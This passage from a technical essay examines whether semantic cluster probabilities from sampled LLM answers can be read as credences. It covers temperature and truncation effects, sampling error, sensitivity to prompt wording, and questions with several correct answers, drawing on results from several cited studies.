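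With $k = 2$, Melbourne is excluded from the single-token example, and Canberra's share rises from 0.60 to 0.67. A top-p threshold of 0.75 has the same effect at temperature 1, because Canberra alone doesn't reach 0.75 but Canberra and Sydney together do. Software usually applies the temperature first, so the effect of top-p depends on the temperature. With the same threshold, Canberra's share is 0.59 at temperature 2 and 1 at temperature 0.5, where Canberra alone passes the threshold. As the temperature falls, Canberra's share jumps from 0.77 to 1 when its probability before truncation passes 0.75.

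Truncation can also favour a meaning that has only one wording. If "Sydney" has probability 0.4 and three Canberra wordings have 0.2 each, $k = 2$ keeps "Sydney" and only one of the Canberra wordings. Sydney's probability rises to 0.67, although Canberra is the more probable meaning without truncation.

The zeros that truncation creates make poor credences. Under the standard rule for updating on evidence, no observation could raise a thinker's credence in Melbourne from 0. But setting $k$ to 3 makes Melbourne's probability positive again without any new evidence.

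### One fitted temperature

Lamb and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on real questions, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Ministral and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 test questions from each of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, ten times per question, and saw the relevant passage only for SQuAD. The researchers compared temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, which earlier work had used, with one they fitted to the data. They fitted it on about 60,000 other questions per dataset, chiefly to make the tokens of the reference answers more probable. They then used 2,000 more questions to choose the version with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

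They repeated this for seven measures of semantic confidence: the count, the sum and the mean of the likelihoods, and four new ways of combining these. The table shows the four new measures for the same ten answers about Australia used to compare the first three. Likelihoods are length-normalised, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the researcher sets, here 0.5.

| Measure | Score of each cluster, before rescaling | Canberra's share |
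|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Count share times the product of its answers' likelihoods | 0.60 |
| Tempered Bayesian | The Bayesian score to the power $1/\alpha$ | 0.79 |
| Gibbs | Count share times that product to the power $\alpha$ | 0.60 |
| Internal consistency | Sum of likelihoods times $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the likelihoods within the cluster | 0.39 |

Lamb and colleagues describe the internal-consistency measure as a penalty on clusters whose answers have different likelihoods, but the penalty is largest when the likelihoods are equal, because that is when entropy is highest. Six equally likely Canberra answers therefore receive the largest possible penalty, a factor of 1/6, and the measure reduces to the mean.

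The next table gives the results for Qwen with the simplest measure, the count. The AUROCs are for semantic entropy. To compute the calibration error, the researchers sorted the questions by semantic confidence into equal-sized groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Dataset and score | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, AUROC | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 (at 1.80) |
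| TriviaQA, calibration error | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Natural Questions, AUROC | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 (at 2.41) |
| Natural Questions, calibration error | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| SQuAD, AUROC | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 (at 1.75) |
| SQuAD, calibration error | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |

These effects are large for a setting that doesn't change the model's parameters. Qwen answers about a third of Natural Questions correctly, so if its calibration error of 0.487 is due entirely to overconfidence, its average semantic confidence is roughly 0.8. With the fitted temperature, the average would be about 0.5. Lamb and colleagues conclude that the method of correcting the probabilities matters more than the choice among the seven measures. The single temperature usually did better than two more flexible corrections, one of which chose a separate temperature for every token.

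SQuAD is the exception for calibration. Qwen gets about 94% of those questions right, so it would have a calibration error of only about 0.06 if it gave the same answer ten times to every question. The low errors in the table are therefore weak evidence that the cluster probability separates right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC of 0.569 suggests that it mostly didn't at that setting. For Mistral, fitting the temperature raised the calibration error on SQuAD from 0.060 to 0.104.

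These AUROCs also depend on how answers are graded. Lamb and colleagues took up to four answers from the most probable cluster and counted the model as right if any matched the reference. When they graded a separately generated answer instead, the AUROC at the fitted temperature on SQuAD fell from 0.780 to 0.707. They prefer to grade the most probable cluster because the older method of grading a separate answer mixes what they call "distinct model beliefs", a phrase that suggests a model has a different belief at each temperature.

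The labels of the two fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1.0, may have been swapped. All the fitted temperatures lie between 1.00 and 2.41, so 1.0 is closer to them than 0.5, but it gives worse results on most tests. Lowering the temperature should also make an overconfident model more overconfident, yet Qwen's calibration error on TriviaQA is much lower at 0.5 than at 1.0. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was 1.00 for five of the seven measures, so their results should match those listed for 1.0. For four of the five, the calibration error is instead within 0.001 of the value listed for 0.5, and the AUROC is within 0.002. The fifth, internal consistency, does not match (0.053 against 0.080). Lamb and colleagues do not discuss the pattern. If the labels are swapped, the results make more sense, because raising the temperature then reduced overconfidence and improved error detection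 at every step for Qwen on the two datasets without passages.

### Why the ranking of questions changes

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it isn't obvious why temperature should affect it. If every question had two possible one-token answers and the analyst could draw unlimited samples, temperature would not change the AUROC. It would raise the odds on every question to the same power, which keeps the questions in the same order of confidence.

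When a question has more than two possible answers, changing the temperature can change which of two questions has the higher semantic confidence. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives two answers to the first question a probability of 0.5 each. For the second question, it gives one answer 0.45 and ten others 0.055 each. The first question has the higher semantic confidence. At temperature 0.5, the first question's confidence is still 0.5, but the second's rises to 0.87 because squaring the probabilities shrinks the small ones proportionally more than the large one.

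Small samples can also hide differences in probability when the temperature is low. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.95 on a question it gets right and 0.75 on one it gets wrong, with one alternative in each case. Ten samples then all agree 60% of the time on the first question and 6% of the time on the second. At temperature 0.5, these figures rise to 97% and 35%. When all ten samples agree, the estimated entropy is 0, so the wrong answer looks as certain as the right one.

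### Does semantic entropy rise with temperature?

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, used temperature to test uncertainty measures. They reason that a higher temperature makes a model's outputs more random, so a good measure should show more uncertainty. They sampled GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperatures 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 and recorded how often each measure rose from one temperature to the next. For their own measure, also called Inv-Entropy, they ask the question in several paraphrases and estimate how much the inputs that could lead to a given output vary.

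| Dataset | Semantic entropy, higher at 1.4 than at 0.3 | Semantic entropy, rises at every step | Inv-Entropy, higher at 1.4 than at 0.3 | Inv-Entropy, rises at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 25.5% | 3.9% | 92.9% | 19.1% |
| SciQ (science) | 27.6% | 2.7% | 75.8% | 14.3% |
| Natural Questions | 39.8% | 2.0% | 91.8% | 22.4% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 42.1% | 2.1% | 90.8% | 18.4% |
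| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.6% | 4.1% | 93.7% | 30.5% |

Semantic entropy was higher at a temperature of 1.4 than at 0.3 on only a quarter of the TriviaQA questions. It didn't necessarily fall on the rest, because the test counts ties as failures. Ties can occur because ten samples can produce only a limited set of entropies, and a model that knows an answer well will give it every time at both temperatures. Song and colleagues also observe that semantic entropy values often cluster around a few points. The figures for all four temperatures are close to what chance would produce. Four scores in random order with no ties would rise at every step in one case out of 24, or 4.2%.

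The test also assumes that a good uncertainty measure changes with temperature, which defenders of the credence reading should reject because a measure of credence should not. On their view, Inv-Entropy's high scores show that it is sensitive to the sampling process. Semantic entropy's low scores would be a good sign if they came from stability, but the test doesn't distinguish estimates that stay the same as temperature rises from estimates that fall.

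### Sampling error

Even at a fixed temperature, an analyst who counts answers only estimates the cluster probability. If the true probability is $P$ and the analyst draws $M$ independent answers, the standard error of the share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{M}}$$

When the cluster probability $P$ is 0.7, the standard error of the sampled share is about 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.06 with 50. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 2,100 samples. With 10 samples, the share is 0.5 or less about 15% of the time and 0.9 or more another 15% of the time.

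Noise of this size makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model's most likely answer has a true probability of 0.7 on every question and is right 70% of the time. That answer's share of the samples will be 0.9 on some questions and 0.5 on others, but it will be right 70% of the time in both groups. If it were always the most frequently sampled answer, the measured calibration error would be about 0.11 with ten samples per question and 0.05 with fifty. For comparison, Qwen's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.080 at the fitted temperature.

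Small samples also bias semantic confidence upwards, because the analyst picks whichever cluster happens to be largest. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true semantic confidence is 0.5, but the average estimate is 0.69 with five samples, 0.62 with ten and 0.56 with fifty.

Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama on Natural Questions. AUROC barely changed, while calibration error fell and began to level off after about ten samples. This is roughly what one would expect if extra samples mainly removed the upward bias, which affects the confidence values more than their order.

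Sampling error doesn't count against the credence reading, just as a voter survey's margin of error doesn't cast doubt on whether voters have preferences. More samples bring the estimate closer to the cluster probability at the chosen settings, but they can't show that those settings are right.

### Is temperature 1 special?

Keeling and Street object that the user chooses the temperature, and that choice cannot determine how confident a model is. In their example, a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 answers, and researchers infer that its credence in that answer is about 95%. If the model was sampled at temperature 1 and had only one alternative answer, the same researchers would infer 99.7% at temperature 0.5 and 81% at temperature 2.

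The objection is strongest for the first token of an answer. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network's internal states up to that point are the same at every temperature. If a credence is one of those states, it can't depend on the temperature, and the cluster probability can match it at no more than one temperature.

The natural reply is that temperature 1 has a special status because training computes the log loss at that temperature, with no tokens excluded. If the right answers to a group of questions are distributed 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that assigns them those probabilities at temperature 1 has an expected log loss of 0.90 nats, compared with 1.02 at temperature 0.5 and 0.94 at temperature 2. Truncation makes the loss infinite whenever it excludes the right answer. Temperature 1 is also where tempering each token and tempering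 whole answers give the same result.

This reply can be tested by checking whether the best-fitting temperature is 1. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 used a fitted $1/\tau$ in this way to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. They show that the log loss is lowest at the temperature where the model's average loss on the real answers equals the average loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. The reply predicts that this temperature is 1 for a base model, and Mattei and Loureiro describe language models as fairly well calibrated after pretraining. If so, there is a good reason to use temperature 1 for base models. But that temperature is the best scale for predicting text, and the text may reflect disagreement among writers instead of uncertainty about the facts.

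For models tuned with rewards, the reply loses its main support, because rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage proportional ones. Changing the temperature can't simply undo the tuning either, because different shares need different temperatures to restore them. In the earlier example with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), tuning raised a calibrated share of 0.7 to 0.99, and restoring it takes a temperature of about 5.7. An answer with a share of 0.9 before tuning needs a temperature of about 4.6.

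A defender could instead choose the temperature that best fits the outcomes, as Lamb and colleagues did. One argument for this is that a single number fitted to 60,000 questions can't encode which of the model's answers are right, so that information still has to come from the model's own probabilities. Lamb and colleagues say that fitting a temperature "adjusts the model's beliefs" to suit a new subject.

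But when an analyst fits the temperature, the analyst sets the scale of the probabilities, and that scale separates a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Suppose a weather forecaster says 90% on days when it rains 75% of the time, and her editor prints 75% instead. The printed forecasts are calibrated, but she still believed 90%. The fitted temperature also depends on the questions the analyst uses. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a model's most probable answer is right on every question in the calibration set, the best temperature is 0, which would give the model's most probable answer to any question a probability of 1.

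Lamb and colleagues report fitted temperatures that differ between datasets and between measures for the same model. On TriviaQA, Qwen's temperature was 1.80 for the count and 1.32 for the mean of the likelihoods. For the count, Llama's was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, both of which ask for facts without a supporting passage. Suppose Llama gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Its confidence would be 0.85 with the TriviaQA temperature and 0.75 with the Natural Questions temperature. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" could appear in either dataset, and nothing in the model determines which of the two numbers is its credence.

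## Whether the cluster probability survives a change of prompt

A model's answers depend on the wording of the question and the sampling settings, but a credence should stay the same when only the wording changes.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* makes this a formal requirement. It defines a credence $c([x],[y])$, where the question $[x]$ is the set of all prompts that ask the same thing and the answer $[y]$ is the set of all replies that mean the same. An experimenter can observe only $g$, the chance that the model generates an answer with that meaning. Treating $g$ as $c$ requires assuming that the two are equal for every question, which the paper calls sampling faithfulness. The paper notes that most research on repeated sampling makes this assumption tacitly. Because $c$ is the same for every wording of a question, if one wording gives Canberra a share of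 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the assumption is false for at least one of them, and an experimenter can find this out without knowing the right answer.

### The rewording objection

Keeling and Street give the example of two prompts, "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". A model can give "Yes" a different probability after each, and any rule that takes the credence from one prompt rather than the other is arbitrary. Keeling and Street allow that temperature has a non-arbitrary value, the one used in training, but wording has no such default. The problem also affects open questions, because grouping answers by meaning does not group prompts that ask the same thing.

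A defender of the credence reading could reply that two wordings seldom carry exactly the same information. People often write "Is it true that...?" about a claim they doubt, so a careful reader might lower their credence a little. A base model's probabilities can also depend on wording because the model predicts what people write after a prompt. Suppose that, in the training text, Canberra follows 90% of exam-style questions about Australia's capital and 60% of casual forum questions about it. The log loss is then lowest if the model gives Canberra 0.9 after an exam-style question and 0.6 after a casual one. Both probabilities are good predictions of text, but they can't both be credences about Australia, because the style of a question isn't evidence about which city is the capital.

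A calibration test could detect this if it asked every question in both styles, but not if it used only one. If the model favoured the same answers in both styles, its success rate would be the same in both. So if its average semantic confidence differed between the styles, the two averages could not both match the success rate.

### What grouping by meaning can absorb

The probabilities of particular phrases can change without changing the cluster probability. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that assesses patients. Under one prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Under a reworded prompt, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase has changed, but the total for urgent care is still 0.60.

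Dixon then tested two models on simulated cases with known probabilities and on text about financial markets. The grouped probabilities stayed largely stable under paraphrase and changed when the evidence changed, as credences should. They also changed when the same evidence appeared in a different order, which should not matter to someone weighing all of it. Dixon had fixed the possible states in advance, which leaves less room for variation than open questions do. In his example, he uses a separate correction, fitted to other cases, to convert the 0.60 into a 0.51 probability that the patient needs urgent care. He doesn't claim to have found the model's "true belief".

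### Shifts in cluster probability on factual questions

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* measures this most directly. It sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.5 to each of two wordings of 1,500 facts from ParaRel, a dataset that expresses each fact in several ways. For a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, the largest cluster's share of the answers differed between the two wordings by 0.163 on average. Much of this could be sampling error. If the true share were 0.7 under both wordings, the shares in two sets of 16 answers would still differ by about 0.13 on average.

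The paper also tested nine other models on 35 facts, with about six wordings of each. The spread in the table appears to be the highest share minus the lowest.

| Model | Average spread across wordings | Average standard deviation across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.52 | 0.19 |
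| Gemma-3-27B | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.68 | 0.27 |

With 16 answers per wording, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of at most 0.125. The bottom six models are well above that. Subtracting the largest possible sampling error leaves a standard deviation of at least 0.13 to 0.24, depending on the model, that must come from the wording.

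The paper attributes the 0.163 to independent sampling for each prompt in one place, but in another it says that sampling noise is not the cause. Its evidence for the second view is that the spread, averaged over six models, grew from 0.438 with four answers per wording to 0.508 with sixteen. Noise would have shrunk with more answers, so the second view is better supported. Some of the growth may be mechanical, however, because the largest cluster's share can't be below 0.25 with four answers but can be as low as about 0.06 with sixteen.

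The paper also describes smaller models as more sensitive to wording, but in its results the LLaMA models' spread rises with size. A small model might look stable because its answers scatter under every wording, which keeps the largest share low. Asking LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step only reduced its spread from 0.498 to 0.488.

These figures could understate or overstate shifts in credence. They compare the largest cluster's share under each wording, even if the largest clusters contain different answers. If a model named Canberra 80% of the time under one wording and Sydney 80% of the time under another, the measured difference would be 0, although Canberra's share had dropped to 20% or less. Sampling at temperature 0.5 can exaggerate differences. If a single-token answer with only one alternative has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.75 under two wordings at temperature 1, its probabilities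 at temperature 0.5 are 0.69 and 0.90.

### A survey of moral choices

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) varied the form of the question more systematically. They gave 28 tuned models 687 moral scenarios with an obvious choice, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one. They put each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two possible actions in either order. They sampled five or ten replies per form at temperature 1 and grouped them by the action chosen. This gives a cluster probability, though for a choice between actions rather than an answer to a factual question.

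Scherrer and colleagues' consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence between each form's distribution and the mean of all six. Suppose a model chooses to stop with probability 0.9 under half of the forms and 0.1 under the other half. The mean is 0.5, each form diverges from it by 0.53 bits, and the score is 0.47, below their threshold of 0.6.

Most models were fairly certain of their choice within each form of the question, but many changed their choice between forms. Three small OpenAI models were certain but inconsistent even on the obvious scenarios, partly because the order of the options affected their choices. Several small models from Google and BigScience were consistent but uncertain. Scherrer and colleagues find the certain but inconsistent models hard to interpret because they seem to hold a definite belief that changes with the form of the question.

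### Evidence from option probabilities and final answers

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) measured the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice options, not the full distribution over meanings. It compared these probabilities before and after a sentence was paraphrased, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Some pretrained models stayed below 0.15, which the paper calls relatively stable, while Qwen-7B-base exceeded 0.5 and the instruction-tuned Dolly models exceeded 1.0. If the paper uses natural logarithms and a question has two options, a divergence of 0.15 could mean that one option's probability moved from 0.77 to 0.50, and a divergence of 0.5 could mean that it moved from 0.95 to 0.50.

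*Hallucination-R1* (2026) tested only final answers. When a small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases, about 34% of the answers failed under a single paraphrase, and about 74% failed under at least one of five. The second figure would be about 87% if each paraphrase had an independent 34% chance of causing a failure, so the failures were partly concentrated on particular questions. The researchers also trained a model to write paraphrases that expose errors. Its paraphrases that caused failures were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that did not.

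*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model's answers to several paraphrases agree when the software always picks the most probable token. This removes sampling noise but gives little information about how far the probabilities shift. If there are two possible answers, the model's answer changes when Canberra's probability drops from 0.51 to 0.49, but not when it drops from 0.99 to 0.60.

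*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that paraphrasing has little effect on entropy. It gives a bound on how much the entropy can change if the output distribution changes only slightly. This assumes that paraphrasing changes the distribution only slightly, which is the point at issue. The bound is also false. If the probabilities of two answers move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy rises by 0.062 nats, while the bound allows 0.044. The paper's experiment perturbed the numerical representation of the prompt instead of rewording it.

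A method that analyses the answers to one prompt can't detect the effect of rewording it. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) uses perturbation theory from quantum physics to estimate how unstable each answer's probability is. It perturbs those probabilities mathematically and doesn't change the prompt.

### Prompt sensitivity before and after tuning

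Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which was tuned with human feedback. They spread 12 samples per question over different numbers of paraphrases. To measure uncertainty, they represented each answer as a point in a space of meanings, then calculated how widely the points were scattered and how much of the scatter came from differences between paraphrases. Some of those differences arise by chance, because the averages of small samples vary.

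| Measure | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: AUROC with one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA: AUROC with six wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions: AUROC with one wording | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions: AUROC with six wordings | 0.779 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA: scatter due to wording, two wordings (chance: 16.7%) | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| Natural Questions: scatter due to wording, two wordings (chance: 16.7%) | 25.5% | 32.1% |

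Cox and colleagues conclude that the base model generalises well from wording to meaning and that tuning makes models more sensitive to prompts. The AUROCs fit this, since using more paraphrases improved them much more for the chat model. But differences between paraphrases also account for a share of the base model's scatter well above the chance level, and on TriviaQA that share is closer to the chat model's than to chance. The chat model's share may also be high because its answers vary little overall, so that even small differences between paraphrases make up much of the variation. These results support only a difference of degree between the models, and they concern the scatter of answers at temperature 0.6, not cluster probabilities.

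### Averaging over prompts

An analyst who doesn't want to favour one wording can average over many. If $p(z)$ is the weight of wording $z$, the averaged cluster probability is

$$\bar P(C) = \sum_z p(z)\,P(C \mid z)$$

This is the chance that the model gives an answer meaning $C$ when someone picks the wording at random with those weights. Scherrer and colleagues use equal weights and acknowledge that the analyst has to choose them, because nobody has a good model of how users phrase questions. The choice affects the result. Suppose Canberra gets 0.9 under two formal wordings and 0.5 under two casual ones. The average is 0.70, but it drops to 0.58 if the analyst adds six more casual wordings that also give 0.5. Weighting by real users' habits would be less arbitrary, but the average would change with those habits even if the model stayed the same.

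Cox and colleagues say that the equal-weight average over wordings is the model's true distribution for the meaning of the question. They support this with a theorem showing that the average over randomly sampled wordings converges on the average over all wordings as the sample grows. The theorem justifies estimating the average by sampling, but calling that average the true distribution depends on their assumption that all wordings are equally likely.

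The results also depend on which prompts researchers choose. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses 120 prompts for each question, combining 30 paraphrases with four instructions. One instruction is to give "the most likely factual answer". A model that follows it should always give its top answer, even if it would otherwise answer in proportion to its credences, so this instruction could change the shares without changing the model's beliefs. When a program writes the paraphrases, the results also depend on the program. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that its scores may become less useful if the paraphrases drift in meaning or lack variety. Generating the paraphrases and running six versions of each input made its method 23 to 83 times slower than running the model once.

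Averaging over forms of the prompt can also hide variation between them. A model that stops with probability 0.9 under half of the forms and 0.1 under the rest has the same average, 0.5, as a model that stops with probability 0.5 under every form, but only the second behaves as if it had a credence of 0.5.

Keeling and Street consider a multi-prompt version of repeated sampling and say it would need its own theoretical justification, which would have to explain why the average reflects the model's credence. One possible justification is that each wording gives the credence plus a random error, and averaging cancels the errors out. This assumes that a single credence exists and that the results centre on it. Averaging would not remove errors that all the wordings share. For example, if a model has a credence of 0.7 but reward training has raised its shares to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 under three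 wordings, the average is 0.97.

Sampling answers from several wordings of a question can improve error detection, but that doesn't justify treating the averaged probability as a single believer's credence. With 12 samples from GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, Cox and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.801 when all the samples came from one wording and 0.831 when they came from four. On Natural Questions, six wordings raised the AUROC from 0.611 to 0.633. But averaging can also improve probabilities that come from different believers. If two strangers give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, an average of 0.65, while the log loss of their average probability, 0.6, is 0.51. Log loss is convex, so the averaged probability never has a higher loss than the average of the individual losses.

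### How large a shift counts against a credence

Small shifts in the cluster probability don't count against its being a credence, since people's answers also depend on wording. Keeling and Street suggest that a person with a given credence may tend to report confidence levels near it, even if no single report is reliable.

Human framing effects are not a close comparison for larger shifts. Surveys often give different wordings to different people, so the effect is a difference between groups. Someone who hears both wordings in a row can notice that they mean the same thing and give the same answer. Scherrer and colleagues cleared the model's context before every question, as is usual in experiments on repeated sampling, so the model could not compare the two wordings.

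Betting gives a rough idea of when a shift is too large. If Canberra's share is 0.5 under one wording and 0.9 under another, and the model trades at those prices, someone could buy a bet from it that pays one dollar if Canberra is the capital for 50 cents, sell it back for 90, and make 40 cents whichever city is the capital. A gap of three percentage points would yield only three cents, which small trading costs could wipe out. A shift is even harder to reconcile with a single credence when it changes the favoured answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under one prompt and the Arctic fox under another.

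The cluster probability is supposed to capture differences between questions, and if it were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them, its standard deviation would be 0.29. For six of the nine models in the ParaRel test, wording alone contributed a standard deviation of at least 0.13 to 0.24, or about half to four fifths as much. For those models at temperature 0.5, the confidence measured from one prompt may reflect the wording nearly as much as the fact in question.

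## Questions with several correct answers

A cluster probability could fail to be a credence even if it stayed the same under every wording and temperature, because some questions have more than one correct answer. Suppose someone asks a model to name a prime number below 10, and it answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 a quarter of the time each. The semantic confidence is 0.25 and the semantic entropy is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats, compared with 0.6 and 0.90 nats in the example about Australia's capital. By both measures the model seems less sure about primes than about the capital, although it may be certain that each of the four numbers is prime.

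### One unit of probability for four true claims

The 0.25 fits the proposition "7 is the answer I will give". An answer names only one number, so the propositions of this kind for 2, 3, 5 and 7 exclude one another, and their probabilities have to sum to 1. The proposition "7 is a prime below 10" is compatible with 5 being prime too. Anyone who knows the primes has a credence of 1 in each of the four claims of this second kind, and these credences sum to 4.

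In general, the credences that each candidate is correct sum to the number of correct candidates one expects:

$$\sum_i cr(a_i \text{ is correct}) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of correct candidates}]$$

If exactly one candidate is correct, the right-hand side is 1, so dividing the shares by their total is harmless. With the four primes, the right-hand side should be 4, but the clustering procedure still makes the shares sum to 1. A bookmaker who used the shares as prices would collect one dollar in total for four bets, each paying a dollar if its number is prime, and would then have to pay out four dollars.

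Multiplying the shares by four wouldn't fix them. The analyst would have to know how many answers are correct, and the shares also depend on how readily each answer comes up. If a model names 7 with probability 0.6, 2 with 0.2, 3 with 0.15 and 5 with 0.05, multiplying by four gives 2.4 for 7, which is too high to be a probability, and 0.2 for 5. People may seldom say 5 when asked for a prime, but that is no reason to doubt that 5 is prime.

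Better training on text would not bring the shares closer to credences either. If writers pick each of the four primes equally often, the log loss is lowest when the model gives each one 0.25. In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, the model is then calibrated, because its favoured answer has probability 0.25 and matches the number in the text 25% of the time, even though all of its answers are correct.

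### Ignorance and variety

A model's answers can vary because it lacks the information to identify the right one, or because several are acceptable. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, and the second is one form of aleatoric uncertainty. A single entropy figure doesn't separate the two. In each of the following cases, a model assigns each of four answers a probability of 0.25.

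| What the model knows | Its answers | Entropy (nats) | Reasonable credence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 are prime | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Three of the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 9 are prime, but not which | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Someone was born in one of four towns, but not which | The four towns | 1.39 | 0.25 |

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, express the difference as a formula. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over meanings and $p^*$ the true distribution of answers. The cross-entropy between them, which is the model's average log loss on answers drawn from $p^*$, splits into two parts:

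$$CE(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + KL(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures the variety among true answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and Tomov and colleagues treat it as the model's ignorance. If the four primes are equally common as answers, the variety is 1.39, and the model that gives each prime a probability of 1/4 has an ignorance of 0. In the birthplace case, the variety is 0 and the model's ignorance is 1.39.

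When only one answer is correct, $H(p^*)$ is 0 and the ignorance is $-\ln p$ of the correct answer. High entropy then guarantees some ignorance, because if no answer has a large share, the correct one can't either. When several answers can be correct, high entropy no longer guarantees this. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of $p$ can recover the ignorance. For any $p$ over $K$ answers, $p^*$ could equal $p$, which makes the ignorance 0, or only the model's least favoured answer could be correct. That answer has a share of at most $1/K$, so the ignorance would be at least $\ln K$. Better sampling or grouping can't solve this problem, because it remains even when every cluster probability is known exactly.

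### Experiments with "name one" questions

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions cover awards, political offices, regions, mathematics (including prime numbers), rivers and languages. A typical question asks for a person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years allows more correct answers while hardly changing the wording. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in percent. Agreement measures how closely the sampled answers match, and is close to a cluster probability. In this version of P(True), the model judges its answer without seeing the other samples.

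| Measure | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

On average, agreement roughly matches accuracy for questions with a single correct answer, but it is 26 points below accuracy for questions with six. The model became more accurate as its samples agreed less. Agreement also fell nearly three times as far for the 70-billion-parameter Llama as for the 8-billion one (0.154 against 0.056). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model knowing more of the correct answers and so alternating among them. If so, greater knowledge lowered agreement in this experiment, even though agreement is supposed to measure confidence.

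In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single correct answer, one has several correct answers and accepts any of them (such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and one lacks information needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five instruction-tuned models. For each score, they discarded the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions and 0.429 on questions with several answers, although the models were about equally accurate on both. The probability of a single answer has the same problem. If $N$ correct answers share all the probability equally, each has $1/N$, so its uncertainty, measured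 as $-\ln p$, is $\ln N$ even though the model gives no probability to wrong answers.

But dilution isn't the whole explanation. A model's stated confidence in one answer need not shrink because other answers are correct, yet it dropped further than any other score, from an average of 0.611 to 0.262. Models differed widely, with stated confidence still working fairly well for GPT-4.1 but failing for Llama-3.3-70B.

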